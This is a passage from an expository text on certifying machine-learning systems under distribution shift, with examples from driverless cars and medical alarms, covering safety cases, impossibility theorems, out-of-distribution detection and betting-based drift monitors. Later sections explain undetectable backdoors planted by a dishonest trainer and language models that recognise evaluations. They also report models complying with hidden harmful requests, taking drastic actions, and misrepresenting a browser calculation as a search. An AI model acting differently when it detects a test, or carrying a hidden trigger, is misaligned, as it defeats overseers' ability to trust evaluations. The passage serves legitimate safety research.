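One per cent of doubt about whether City B matches City A adds 19 million miles to the driving required. With 20 per cent of doubt, the car needs more driving in City B than it needed in City A, partly because the assessor's prior confidence in the design applies only to City A. Many more miles in City A can even make matters worse, because an extremely good record there may show that City A is unusually easy, which makes it more likely that City B is harder.

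The calculation shows the effect of doubt, but it takes φ as given. Somebody still has to justify that number by comparing the two cities. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" an environment puts on software, a measurement needed to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another.

### A good average and a closed freeway

Kalra and Paddock report that Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles and been in 11 crashes by 2015. That was too little driving to compare the cars' rates of injury and death with those of human drivers. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles when Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020. Suppose a company's driverless taxis reach 300 million miles and cause 80 per cent fewer injuries than human drivers would.

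At Kalra and Paddock's national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human driving would lead to about 231 injuries over this distance, and 80 per cent fewer would be about 46. Chance could not explain a difference that large. But for a fair comparison, the company would need the rate for human drivers on similar roads.

The same mileage would be much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 300 million miles, and cars that were no safer would have about a 4 per cent chance of causing none. Even a record with no deaths would therefore be barely enough to show that the cars match human drivers on deaths, and not enough to show that they are ten times safer.

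As evidence about the environment, such a record has an advantage over a world model because nobody has to describe the streets. The miles cover whatever the cars met, in the proportions they met it, including situations no engineer had thought of.

Now suppose that several of these taxis drive into a stretch of freeway that is closed for construction, and that nobody is hurt.

This wouldn't contradict the 80 per cent figure. The cars can have an excellent average over hundreds of millions of miles and still handle one rare situation badly. Even if the taxis had handled ten freeway closures without trouble, the 95 per cent upper limit on their failure probability per closure would have been 26 per cent, however many ordinary miles they had driven. A bound on the failure rate covers only the kinds of failure that are counted, so a bound based on injuries would leave out this incident, in which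 nobody was hurt.

A regulator could reasonably respond by barring the taxis from freeways and leaving them on the city streets where they have a good record. In effect, this would narrow their operational design domain.

### Safety cases for systems with learned parts

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, tests can't establish the failure rate required of aircraft, so engineers certify aircraft by examining the design until they have strong reasons to believe that it contains few or no faults, then using tests to support that belief. If they are 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults, the chance that it runs without failure over any period is at least 95 per cent, because a system without faults never fails. If the only evidence is n hours of tests without failure, the chance that the system runs for another n hours without failure is about even.

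Successful tests reduce the remaining doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby say that, with this prior confidence, n failure-free hours make another 10n without failure likely. In the worst case, the chance of a failure in those 10n hours is about 3.6 per cent, so most of the confidence comes from the earlier analysis. They combine this with *bootstrapping*, in which a small fleet operates first and its experience supports the case for a larger one. If the fleet will run for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing may be enough to begin. They stress that the method assumes the future will be like the past, so engineers must separately consider changes in the environment and software.

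Nobody can plausibly claim that a pedestrian detector has no faults. Bensalem and colleagues note that failures of learned models are too easy to find. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend guarding learned components with simpler, verified ones, much as in the Simplex architecture. But they admit that a car's guards may themselves need machine learning to perceive other vehicles.

Bensalem and colleagues propose that engineers analyse and test the whole system, since a detector's mistake may or may not affect what the car does. Engineers would also analyse the learned component in detail, give it a statistical guarantee, and then extend that guarantee to the whole system.

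The guarantee for the component depends on a runtime monitor. Engineers record the network's internal features for many inputs, group similar ones and draw a box around each group. The monitor accepts a new decision if its features fall in a box of correct past decisions (a positive box) and rejects it if they fall in a box of wrong ones (a negative box). Engineers use the recorded cases to estimate how often the monitor is wrong within each box and how often future inputs will fall inside any box.

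Bensalem and colleagues leave the formula that combines these estimates to future work. Suppose, for example, that at most 2 per cent of images fall outside the boxes and that the monitor accepts a wrong answer on at most 0.1 per cent of all images. The car then needs another safe response for images outside the boxes and for any the monitor rejects. Both percentages refer to inputs in operation, so recordings from the old cities establish them for the new one only if the cities match.

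Engineers usually combine such evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite a standard definition under which the argument applies to "a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for the old cities therefore does not cover the new one. The stated environment can be narrow, as in one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, which covers a single software version in dry urban daylight, at junctions with traffic lights and at speeds of 10 to 15 metres per second. Even there, they assume a stable mix of situations and call the assumption of independent trials approximate at best.

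Feakins and colleagues criticise recent safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models because many rely mainly on developers' tests that found no dangerous behaviour in the finished model. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not just because they don't crash in tests. A reason why a design is safe may still apply in untested conditions, whereas a clean test result covers only conditions like those in the test.

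### What a proof can add

A proof applies only if every situation lies inside its formal description of the environment, but it then covers even an event that happens once in a trillion hours. A statistical bound can be computed without that description, but it relies on future situations occurring about as often as they did in the tests.

300 million failure-free miles are evidence that the combined rate of failures from all causes, including ones nobody has imagined, is at most about one in 100 million miles under the same conditions. They can't establish a lower rate, and they don't show which rare situations would cause a failure.

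A proof can strengthen the statistical argument by raising the assessor's prior confidence. Verification of an emergency braking program might justify a prior of 90 per cent instead of 10 per cent. In Zhao and colleagues' example, this reduces the required driving from 476 million miles to 69 million. The reduction is justified only if the 90 per cent allows for doubt about the proof's assumptions as well as its logic.

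A proof can also replace one impractically long test with two feasible ones. Suppose a company has proved that its car always stops in time if the road provides a stated amount of grip, and suppose only that assumption about grip is in doubt. A crash then requires both a slippery road and a failure of the fallback system that takes over on slippery roads. If the company drives for 30,000 hours in the new city without meeting a slippery road, it can conclude that the car will meet fewer than one per 10,000 hours. If the fallback succeeds in 30,000 staged encounters with slippery roads, its failure probability is below one in 10,000. Together, these results put the crash rate below one per 100 million hours, with at least 90 per cent confidence. Without the proof, the company would need more than 200 million hours of driving to show this.

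The staged encounters must resemble the real ones, and the 30,000 hours must represent the city's roads throughout the year.

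## Differences that samples and tests do not reveal

A company can sample the new city, monitor its cars or count failure-free miles and still miss important differences from training. Some differences can't show up in its data, however much it collects. Others would appear only in samples too large to collect or in tests that would take too long to run.

### The same images with different answers

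Klivans and colleagues used a complete reversal of the correct answers to limit what any algorithm can certify without labels. Much smaller changes are just as invisible. Imagine two possible versions of the new city, in which the dark upright blur beside a bus stop appears in exactly 1 per cent of images:

- In version A, the blur is always a waiting passenger.
- In version B, the blur is always an advertising column.

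Every image is equally common in both versions, so the company cannot find out which version it has entered by testing unlabelled images. If the blur always showed a passenger in the old cities, version A matches those cities and version B has a conditional shift.

Labelling a small sample solves the problem. A random sample of 300 images has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one blur, and a person at the bus stop can see what it is. The example therefore shows that unlabelled images alone cannot certify a full match, and that a worst-case proof cannot rely on the old answers. It doesn't affect an error rate measured on labelled images.

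### What the impossibility theorems rule out

If labels are unavailable, a reasonable assumption about the two cities might make up for them. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied three candidates:

- **Similar inputs:** the rules under consideration can hardly distinguish the unlabelled images of the two cities.
- **A good joint rule:** some single rule has a low error rate in both cities, so the λ of the sampling theorems is small.
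- **Covariate shift:** each image has the same correct answer in both cities.

They proved that covariate shift and a good joint rule are not enough unless the inputs are also similar. For some pairs of cities, whatever algorithm the company uses and however many images it collects, some set of correct answers will make the algorithm do no better than a coin toss at least half the time. If the new images differ enough from the old ones, many rules fit the old footage equally well but disagree about the new city.

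Covariate shift and similar inputs are not enough without a good joint rule either. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that can be applied to image brightness. Suppose the old city's images have a brightness of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 99 per cent, and none contains a pedestrian. The new city's images have a brightness of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 100 per cent, and all of them contain one. The available rules report a pedestrian whenever the image is darker than some threshold.

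No image occurs in both cities, so no image can have a different correct answer in each, and the covariate shift assumption holds. The inputs are also similar, since the share of images in any brightness range differs by at most two percentage points between the cities. Yet a threshold that classifies every training image correctly misclassifies every image from the new city.

The theorems do not rule out the remaining combination, similar inputs and a good joint rule, which is enough without covariate shift. This is awkward for the car company, because covariate shift is probably the easiest of the three assumptions to defend for pedestrians. The theorems show only that there are pairs of cities on which every algorithm fails. They don't show that real cities are like this, and they don't apply to an algorithm that has labelled images from the new city.

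Ben David and colleagues also warn about the common remedy of giving more weight to the training images that most resemble the new city. Suppose the old images are spread evenly over brightness from 0 to 1, and all contain a pedestrian except those between 0.7 and 0.9. If the system reports a pedestrian in every image darker than a threshold, the best threshold is 0.7, which is wrong only for the brightest tenth. All the new city's images are brighter than 0.9, so the company gives the brightest old images more weight and raises the threshold to 1. The company has the same data whether or not bright images contain pedestrians in the new city, but the change cuts the error rate there from 100 per cent to zero if they do and raises it from zero to 100 per cent if they don't.

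Even very strong prior knowledge may not replace a labelled image from the new city. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that the number of images needed can grow without limit as the number of possible images grows. According to Redko and colleagues, this is true even if the company knows that every image in the new city has the same answer, and that each is at least half as common in the old cities as in the new one. A single labelled image from the new city would reveal that answer. Without one, the company has to find an image that occurs in both its labelled old footage and its new sample, which again takes roughly 10¹⁵ images if there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible images. Ben-David and Urner also found that in some settings most of the large sample can consist of unlabelled images from the new city, which are usually cheap.

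Another approach is to train a network to represent images in a way that carries over to new environments. Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, proved that this can't work reliably without some knowledge of those environments. For every unfamiliar environment in which a learned representation does better than a useless one that is the same for every image, there are many in which it does worse. The theorem counts every imaginable environment, including absurd ones. Ruan and colleagues got better results on standard benchmarks by using images paired with captions. People had written captions for many kinds of picture, and these supplied some of the needed knowledge because a photograph and a sketch of a dog tend to have similar captions.

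### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, developed a program that warns doctors when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the program's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

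The researchers evaluated Epic's program by its *AUC*, the measure Ruchkin and colleagues used for their monitors. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the program raised an alarm in 18 per cent of stays and still missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis.

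Comparing Michigan's records with Epic's might have shown that the patients differed in age or illness, but to measure how badly the program ranked them, the researchers needed to know who had developed sepsis. Sepsis labels are less clear than labels on street photographs, because doctors have no single definitive test for sepsis and researchers use several definitions. Part of the gap in performance could come from a different definition, which would make it a conditional shift.

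The case supports measuring accuracy on labelled local data rather than relying on a developer's figures from elsewhere, even if a proof shows that the developer calculated them correctly.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A hospital or car company might settle for a program that recognises unfamiliar inputs, so that a doctor can take over or the car can slow down. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies when an algorithm can learn to do this. The algorithm trains only on familiar inputs, but in use it receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones and has to tell them apart. Unlike the PQ learning algorithms, it has no sample from deployment.

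Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can, in general, learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if some inputs can come from either the training source or the unfamiliar one. The training data are the same whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be, so the algorithm can't prepare for all the possibilities.

The task can be impossible even if the two kinds of input never overlap. Fang and colleagues found that, without overlap, detectors built from a standard type of neural network can learn the task if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible 52-by-52-pixel colour images with 256 levels per colour has more than 19,500 digits.

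Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened this result and disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable. They used simple rules, each of which accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. Suppose that each image is such a number, and that all unfamiliar images share one value that familiar images never have. A detector that rejects only that value is perfect, but no finite sample of familiar images reveals which value it is. A detector that accepts values absent from the sample may accept the unfamiliar one, while a detector that rejects them may reject nearly every later familiar image.

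They also calculated that if a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, every algorithm has an average error rate of at least α(1 − α) in some cases. When α is 10 per cent, this minimum is 9 per cent, compared with an error rate of 10 per cent for a detector that accepts every input.

Further assumptions make the task possible. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish between detectors that eventually become accurate and those for which engineers can calculate in advance how many examples they need:

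| What engineers know, besides that the two kinds never overlap | Can a detector become accurate? | Can engineers calculate the number of examples in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| A minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Only if they can also limit how widely the familiar inputs spread |
| A limit on how sharply the probability density of either kind can change | Yes | Only if they can also limit how widely the familiar inputs spread |
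| The familiar inputs fill a convex region, one without dents or holes | Not with two or more dimensions | No |
| The familiar inputs fill a convex region and have a probability density | Yes | No |

If the minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is known, the detector can accept anything closer than that distance to a training example and reject everything else. It then accepts no unfamiliar inputs, and with enough training examples it rejects few familiar ones. But the company has to know the minimum distance before it has seen any unfamiliar images, and a tram photographed head-on in fog may look much like a bus.

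These detectors work reasonably well on standard benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and the benchmarks may have helpful properties, such as a clear separation between familiar and unfamiliar images. Fang and colleagues' results likewise support detection when images differ clearly in both subject and style. Both findings weaken the case for monitors that must recognise anything unfamiliar in a camera image. A monitor that checks a declared condition, such as speed or temperature, doesn't have this problem because engineers have already specified what it has to detect.

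### Rare inputs

Some differences are observable but too rare to appear in a sample of reasonable size. Suppose people on mobility scooters appear in one image per million in the old cities and ten per million in the new one. If the detector always misses them, these failures become ten times as common, though the change adds only 0.000009 to the total variation distance.

A sample of 100,000 independent images from the new city has a 37 per cent chance of containing no mobility scooter. Even one sighting would prove little, because a sample of that size from the old cities has about a 10 per cent chance of containing one. To be 95 per cent sure of seeing one, the company needs about 300,000 images from the new city. It can photograph mobility scooters deliberately, but only if someone thinks to include them.

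Sample-based certificates and records of failure-free driving can miss differences between the training and deployment environments. A worst-case proof is less vulnerable to this problem, because a world model that allows for any road user moving at up to a stated speed already covers mobility scooters.

### Behaviour that testing cannot find

An input can also be rare because somebody has kept it secret. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest firm hired to train a model can plant a backdoor in it. The model behaves like an honestly trained one on ordinary inputs but changes its answer when an input contains a slight alteration that only the firm knows how to make. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, testing the model cannot feasibly uncover an input on which it differs from the honest one. For some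 restricted kinds of model, reading the weights doesn't help either.

A certificate based on samples can therefore be correct but misleading. If the company tests the detector on 10,000 random images from the new city, none will contain the secret alteration, and the measured error rate will be correct for that distribution. If somebody then starts wearing a jacket that produces the alteration, the deployment distribution changes and the certificate no longer applies. Testing on ten billion ordinary images would not have revealed the problem. The detector also passes any agreed list of tests that a computer can run in reasonable time.

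Proof handles this case better than testing. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a backdoored model can be indistinguishable from a robust one even though a tiny change to any input can flip its answer. A sound verifier cannot prove that model robust, because the claim is false. The verifier might only run out of time, which also happens with networks that have no backdoor, but the company could refuse to use any model without a proof. Safety arguments that assume the network could make any mistake, like the one for TaxiNet, also hold because they don't depend on who trained the network.

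### Models that recognise a test

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, test them for dangerous behaviour before release, often in invented scenarios. They then have to assume that the models will behave similarly with real users. This assumption is doubtful if the models can distinguish tests from real use.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked nine leading models to judge whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from a test or from real use. They measured performance by AUC, which is how well a model's scores rank test transcripts above real ones. The highest AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model carries out a task with tools.

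An AUC implies a minimum total variation distance t between the two sets of transcripts. Choose any threshold and flag every transcript whose score exceeds it. "The score exceeds the threshold" is an event, so the share of tests flagged can exceed the share of real transcripts flagged by at most t. Now plot the share of tests flagged against the share of real transcripts flagged, for every threshold. The AUC is the area under this curve, within a square whose sides are 1. Since the curve is never more than t above the diagonal, it must leave out a triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length 1 − t. Therefore

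AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − t)²/2.

For an AUC of 0.83, (1 − t)² is at most 0.34, so t is at least about 0.42. For an AUC of 0.95, t is at least about 0.68. A better judge could only raise these lower bounds.

If a model never misbehaves in tests, the total variation bound therefore does not rule out misbehaviour in 42 per cent or more of real conversations. This worst case seemed unlikely for the traffic-sign network, because nothing made its mistakes coincide with the Belgian signs. But a language model that can recognise a test could make its behaviour depend on whether it is being tested.

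A model that can recognise a test may not act on that recognition. The models in the Needham study were answering a direct question, but information that distinguishes tests from real use may be present in a model even when nobody asks for it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier applied to the internal activity of six openly available models separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7.

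*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with 12 models and found AUCs between 0.76 and 0.89, which imply distances of at least 0.31 to 0.53. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. However, some of the distance may come from how researchers assembled the transcripts. All the judges rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. The researchers also had to use public conversations, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

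These results most weaken probabilistic assurance that relies on staged tests. They also make it harder to define a match as "no difference that a given set of tests can find". A company can choose tests that bear on a pedestrian detector's mistakes, but tests for a language model would have to cover every difference the model can detect, and nobody knows how to list them all. A program that blocks a forbidden action still works, because it checks the action whether or not the model classifies its situation as a test.

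### Making tests more like real use

One response is to make the invented scenarios more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated coding environment in which one language model simulates both the user and the computer for the model under test. On ordinary coding tasks, the models could hardly distinguish the simulation from real use. The best model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But when the scenario offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models still recognised it as a test. Souly and colleagues suggest that such recognition may be unavoidable for some dangers, since developers probably don't yet use models for the high-stakes tasks in which those dangers arise.

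In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the model under test criticise several versions of each new message in the scenario and choose the one that looked most like real use. They then asked the model to compare the finished test with a real conversation. If the two were indistinguishable, it would pick the test as more realistic half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the test 26 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent without this method, while GPT-5.5 rose only from 1 to 6 per cent. Even after the improvement, the distance for GPT-5.5 is at least about 0.65, though the comparison used only 20 real conversations.

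Making the tests more realistic also changed the results. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse, often by going along with harmful requests hidden in routine work. GPT-5.5 behaved better, partly because the realistic versions left out the blunt provocations that had led it to take drastic action. As the tests became more realistic, they also drifted from the behaviour the researchers had set out to study, especially for GPT-5.5.

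In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used real conversations with an earlier model instead of invented scenarios. They removed the last reply from each conversation and had the new model write its own. When GPT-5.2 judged whether transcripts were tests, it flagged at least 98.9 per cent of traditional tests and 5.38 per cent of real conversations, so the distance between them is at least 0.93. It flagged simulated conversations at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the distance between simulated and real conversations, because another judge might notice something that this one missed.

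The method can also produce forecasts that the company can check after release. Williams and colleagues used it to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecast got the direction right 84 per cent of the time. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. On average, however, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

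Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated software and the real system, not from changes in what people asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that old conversations can be a good guide to new ones when a model is replaced by a similar one. Such forecasts are useful evidence about common misbehaviour, but they cannot certify a failure rate because they can be wrong by a factor of 21.

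This method can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including. Developers could include more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and correct for this in the estimate. But if a new model can use a tool that its predecessor lacked, the old conversations may contain no situation in which that tool could do harm.

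## Whether a check made today holds tomorrow

Suppose the company photographs the new city thoroughly in June, labels the images and certifies the detector's error rate. By December the afternoons are dark, the city has opened a tram line, and some of the cars' lenses are scratched. The certificate is still correct about June, but to rely on it in December, the company needs evidence that nothing important has changed. It must keep collecting that evidence as long as the cars drive.

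Repeating an ordinary statistical test makes a false alarm increasingly likely. If a test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the company runs it on fresh data every day, the chance of at least one false alarm within 60 days is 95 per cent, even if nothing in the city changes. Statisticians have developed tests that avoid this problem, however often the company looks at the results. Unlike monitors derived from a proof, these tests don't need a model of the street.

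### Betting against the certificate

In *testing by betting*, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the certificate is false. No bet is favourable while the certificate is true, so large winnings are evidence against it.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, apply this to a model's error rate. Let ε be the highest acceptable rate, and let z be 1 if the detector gets an image wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Each image multiplies the gambler's wealth by

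1 + λ(z − ε),

where λ is the stake, which the gambler chooses before learning the result. With ε = 10 per cent and λ = 2, a correct answer multiplies the wealth by 0.8 and a mistake by 2.8. If the detector errs on exactly 10 per cent of images, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. A short run might go like this:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
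| Result | Mistake | Correct | Mistake | Mistake | Correct | Mistake |
| Wealth afterwards | 2.80 | 2.24 | 6.27 | 17.56 | 14.05 | 39.34 |

The company raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/a. By a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, the probability of this ever happening while the certificate is true is at most a. To see why, suppose many gamblers play, and each stops on reaching 20. Since no bet is favourable, their average final wealth cannot exceed 1. If more than one in 20 of them reached 20, the average would exceed 1. So with a threshold of 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. In the table, the alarm comes at the sixth image.

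If the error rate jumps to 30 per cent just as the betting starts, this gambler's wealth typically reaches 20 after about 20 images. But at an error rate of 10 per cent, the wealth typically shrinks by about 9 per cent per image. After 1,000 such images, so little is left that detecting the same jump takes about 660 images. Timans and colleagues reduce this problem by basing the stake on the recent error rate and betting nothing while that rate is below the limit.

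They tested the method on a program that flags unfamiliar images, while the share of unfamiliar images rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. Their betting monitor, which used the last 50 results to set its stakes, took an average of 349 steps to detect that the error rate had passed 10 per cent. Tracking the average error over the last 50 results took 77 steps. But the simple average exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate at 71 per cent of the program's possible settings, while the betting monitor raised no false alarms.

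### Comparing new images with old ones

This monitor needs the correct answer for each image. A *conformal test martingale* can work without labels. The company gives every image a score, such as how uncertain the detector is about it, and finds the share p of images so far with a higher score. The method assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the images carries no information. This is weaker than assuming that they are i.i.d. Under exchangeability, with ties broken at random, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A gambler who expects unusually uncertain images can multiply the wealth by 1.5 − p each time, which averages 1 if nothing has changed. ("Martingale" is the mathematical name for the wealth in a fair game.)

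The usual version adds each new image to the pool for later comparisons, so after a shift, new images are compared partly with others from after the shift. Suppose the pool starts with 1,000 old images and every image from the changed city scores higher than all of them. At first p is close to 0. After 1,000 new images, half the pool comes from the changed city and p averages about 0.25. After 9,000, it averages 0.45, close to the 0.5 expected without a shift. A large shift will have set off the alarm long before then, but the evidence for a small one may fade before the wealth reaches the threshold.

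One remedy is to compare every new image with the same 1,000 old ones, but if those happen to be slightly clearer than is typical, images from an unchanged city will keep ranking as slightly uncertain, and a gambler can profit from that indefinitely. Earlier in 2026, Shaer and colleagues therefore introduced a tax on each bet, based on how far a sample of that size could plausibly differ from its source. With that many images and 95 per cent confidence, the average of p has to differ from 0.5 by more than about 0.043 before the gambler can expect to profit. The tax also reduces the gambler's wealth during periods without change.

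*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) keeps the tax but divides the initial money among many gamblers, one of whom starts betting at each step. Gamblers who haven't started lose nothing. The one who starts just after the 8,000th image receives only about a millionth of the money and has to double it about 24 times to reach 20, but that is still much faster than recovering from 8,000 losing bets.

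In tests on photographs, Liu and colleagues showed the monitor 8,000 clean images followed by severely corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images, the median delay before it detected the shift was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method. The new monitor detected 82 per cent of the shifts within 100 images and kept its false-alarm rate below 5 per cent. The earlier method detected none that quickly. They also prove that some delay is unavoidable. If a monitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the shift, even if its designer knows exactly what the shift will look like.

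*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) avoids the tax by calculating the exact odds. Three reference scores leave four gaps, and the first new score is equally likely to fall into each. If it lands in the top gap, the chance that the next one does too is 2/5, because a gap that one score has landed in is probably wide. Betting at these odds is fair even though the reference scores never change.

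They tested the method on small photographs with severe corruption from the first image, and counted the images each monitor needed to detect 80 per cent of the shifts:

| Reference images | Exact odds | Growing reference | Fixed reference with a tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | Not reached within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

With 1,000 reference values and simpler simulated shifts, the advantage over the taxed method was only 10 to 23 per cent. Both teams compared their monitors with the taxed method but not with each other's, so it is unclear which monitor is faster after a long quiet period.

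### Ignoring harmless changes

A city's streets change from month to month, so a sensitive monitor will eventually go off over something harmless, such as a change in umbrella colours. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor meant to raise an alarm only for shifts that damage the predictions. In its example, a program that predicts sepsis may even improve if the patients become somewhat younger, but it may fail if they become much older than those in training or if a new microbe makes children severely ill.

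WATCH runs two betting monitors. When the first, which uses only the inputs, detects a change, the system estimates how much more or less common each kind of input has become and weights the old cases accordingly. The main monitor, which also uses the correct answers, then tests whether the new cases fit the weighted old ones and raises an alarm if they don't. An alarm from the main monitor alone suggests a conditional shift, while alarms from both suggest a covariate shift too large to correct.

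With the chance of a false alarm limited to 1 per cent, WATCH took about 116 cases on average to detect a conditional shift in medical-spending data, compared with 537 for an earlier method that tracks errors directly. On two other datasets, WATCH averaged 190 and 173 cases, compared with 603 and 803 for the earlier method.

The inputs may no longer match even if the main monitor raises no alarm, because its designers intended it not to react to mild covariate shifts. The first four versions of the paper also left out a condition that the false-alarm guarantee requires: new data may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample to the guarantee without it, using three observations. The condition holds in their experiments, so those results stand.

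### What silence shows

These monitors can limit the chance of a false alarm without any knowledge of the shift, because that limit only has to hold when nothing has changed. They offer no such limit on the chance of missing a shift, because it would have to hold for every possible shift, including those almost too small to measure.

Timans and colleagues prove that their monitor eventually detects an error rate that stays above the limit permanently, but the proof gives no deadline unless the size of the excess is known. Suppose the detector's error rate rises from 10 to 15 per cent. The gambler who always stakes 2 will typically lose about 3.5 per cent of his money per image and will probably never raise an alarm, even though the certificate is clearly false. If he staked 0.5, he would typically raise one after about 250 images. The company can't choose the best stake in advance because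 it doesn't know the new error rate.

Some shifts don't change the chosen measurement. Kuang and Xia simulated scores that spread out while their average stayed the same. Monitors that look for generally higher or lower ranks detected almost none of these shifts in 1,000 observations. A version that compares the extremes with the middle detected nearly all of them, but someone has to think to include it.

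Waiting longer doesn't always help either. Kuang and Xia prove that the size of the reference sample can limit the chance of ever detecting a shift. Endless driving would reveal the new distribution perfectly but add no information about the old one. If the scores follow a bell curve and shift by a tenth of a standard deviation, a monitor with 100 reference images that limits false alarms to 5 per cent for every possible distribution has at most about a 26 per cent chance of detecting the shift. With 1,000 reference images the limit rises to about 94 per cent, so the company should keep plenty of its old footage.

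Labels may also arrive too late. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, uses the term "blind period" for the time between a decision and the discovery of whether it was right. For card fraud, this period lasts days or weeks. Solozobov simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 transactions. Monitoring without labels detected every shift that changed the inputs. It missed every shift that changed only how labels depend on inputs, as the impossibility results for unlabelled data predict.

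Labelling a small share of cases helps detect a shift, but slowly. *Available Guardrails* tested a monitor on a program that routes customer requests, after turning a fraction of the program's confident correct answers into errors. The monitor labelled 5 per cent of the traffic and ran an ordinary test at 40 checkpoints, corrected for repetition. When the shift affected 2.5 per cent of outcomes, the monitor raised an alarm within 2,000 probes only 11.3 per cent of the time. Recertifying the program with fresh labels after a 5 per cent shift restored its precision to about 91 per cent, but the program could answer only about half the requests. After a 10 per cent shift, it had to decline them all.

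A betting monitor would face much the same difficulty. If the detector's error rate rises from 5 to 7.5 per cent, the monitor typically needs about 520 labelled images to grow its money to 20 times the starting amount, even with the best possible stake. If the company labels one image in 20, the detector will process about 10,400 images by then and make about 260 more mistakes than it would have at the old rate.

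### Reversing the burden of proof

An *equivalence test* assumes that the two cities differ unless the evidence shows that any difference is within a stated margin. Drug regulators use such tests to decide whether a generic medicine behaves like the original.

Suppose 10 per cent of the training images show night, and the company wants to confirm that the share in the new city is within two percentage points of that figure. Five of the 50 images it samples there show night. An ordinary test finds no difference, but the sample is also compatible with a true share of about 17 per cent, so the company fails the equivalence test. Even if exactly 10 per cent of the sample shows night, it needs about 610 images to pass. The equivalence test gives the company a much better incentive, because it can no longer pass by collecting too little data.

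A betting test can also be reversed to show that the error rate is below the limit. Timans and colleagues describe a gambler who bets on this, and whose wealth is multiplied after each answer by 1 + λ(ε − z), where ε is the limit, λ sets the size of the bet, and z is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. With ε = 10 per cent and λ = 1, a correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1.1 and a mistake multiplies it by 0.1. If the gambler starts with 1, the wealth passes 20 after 32 correct answers in a row, and the company can then be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 10 per cent.

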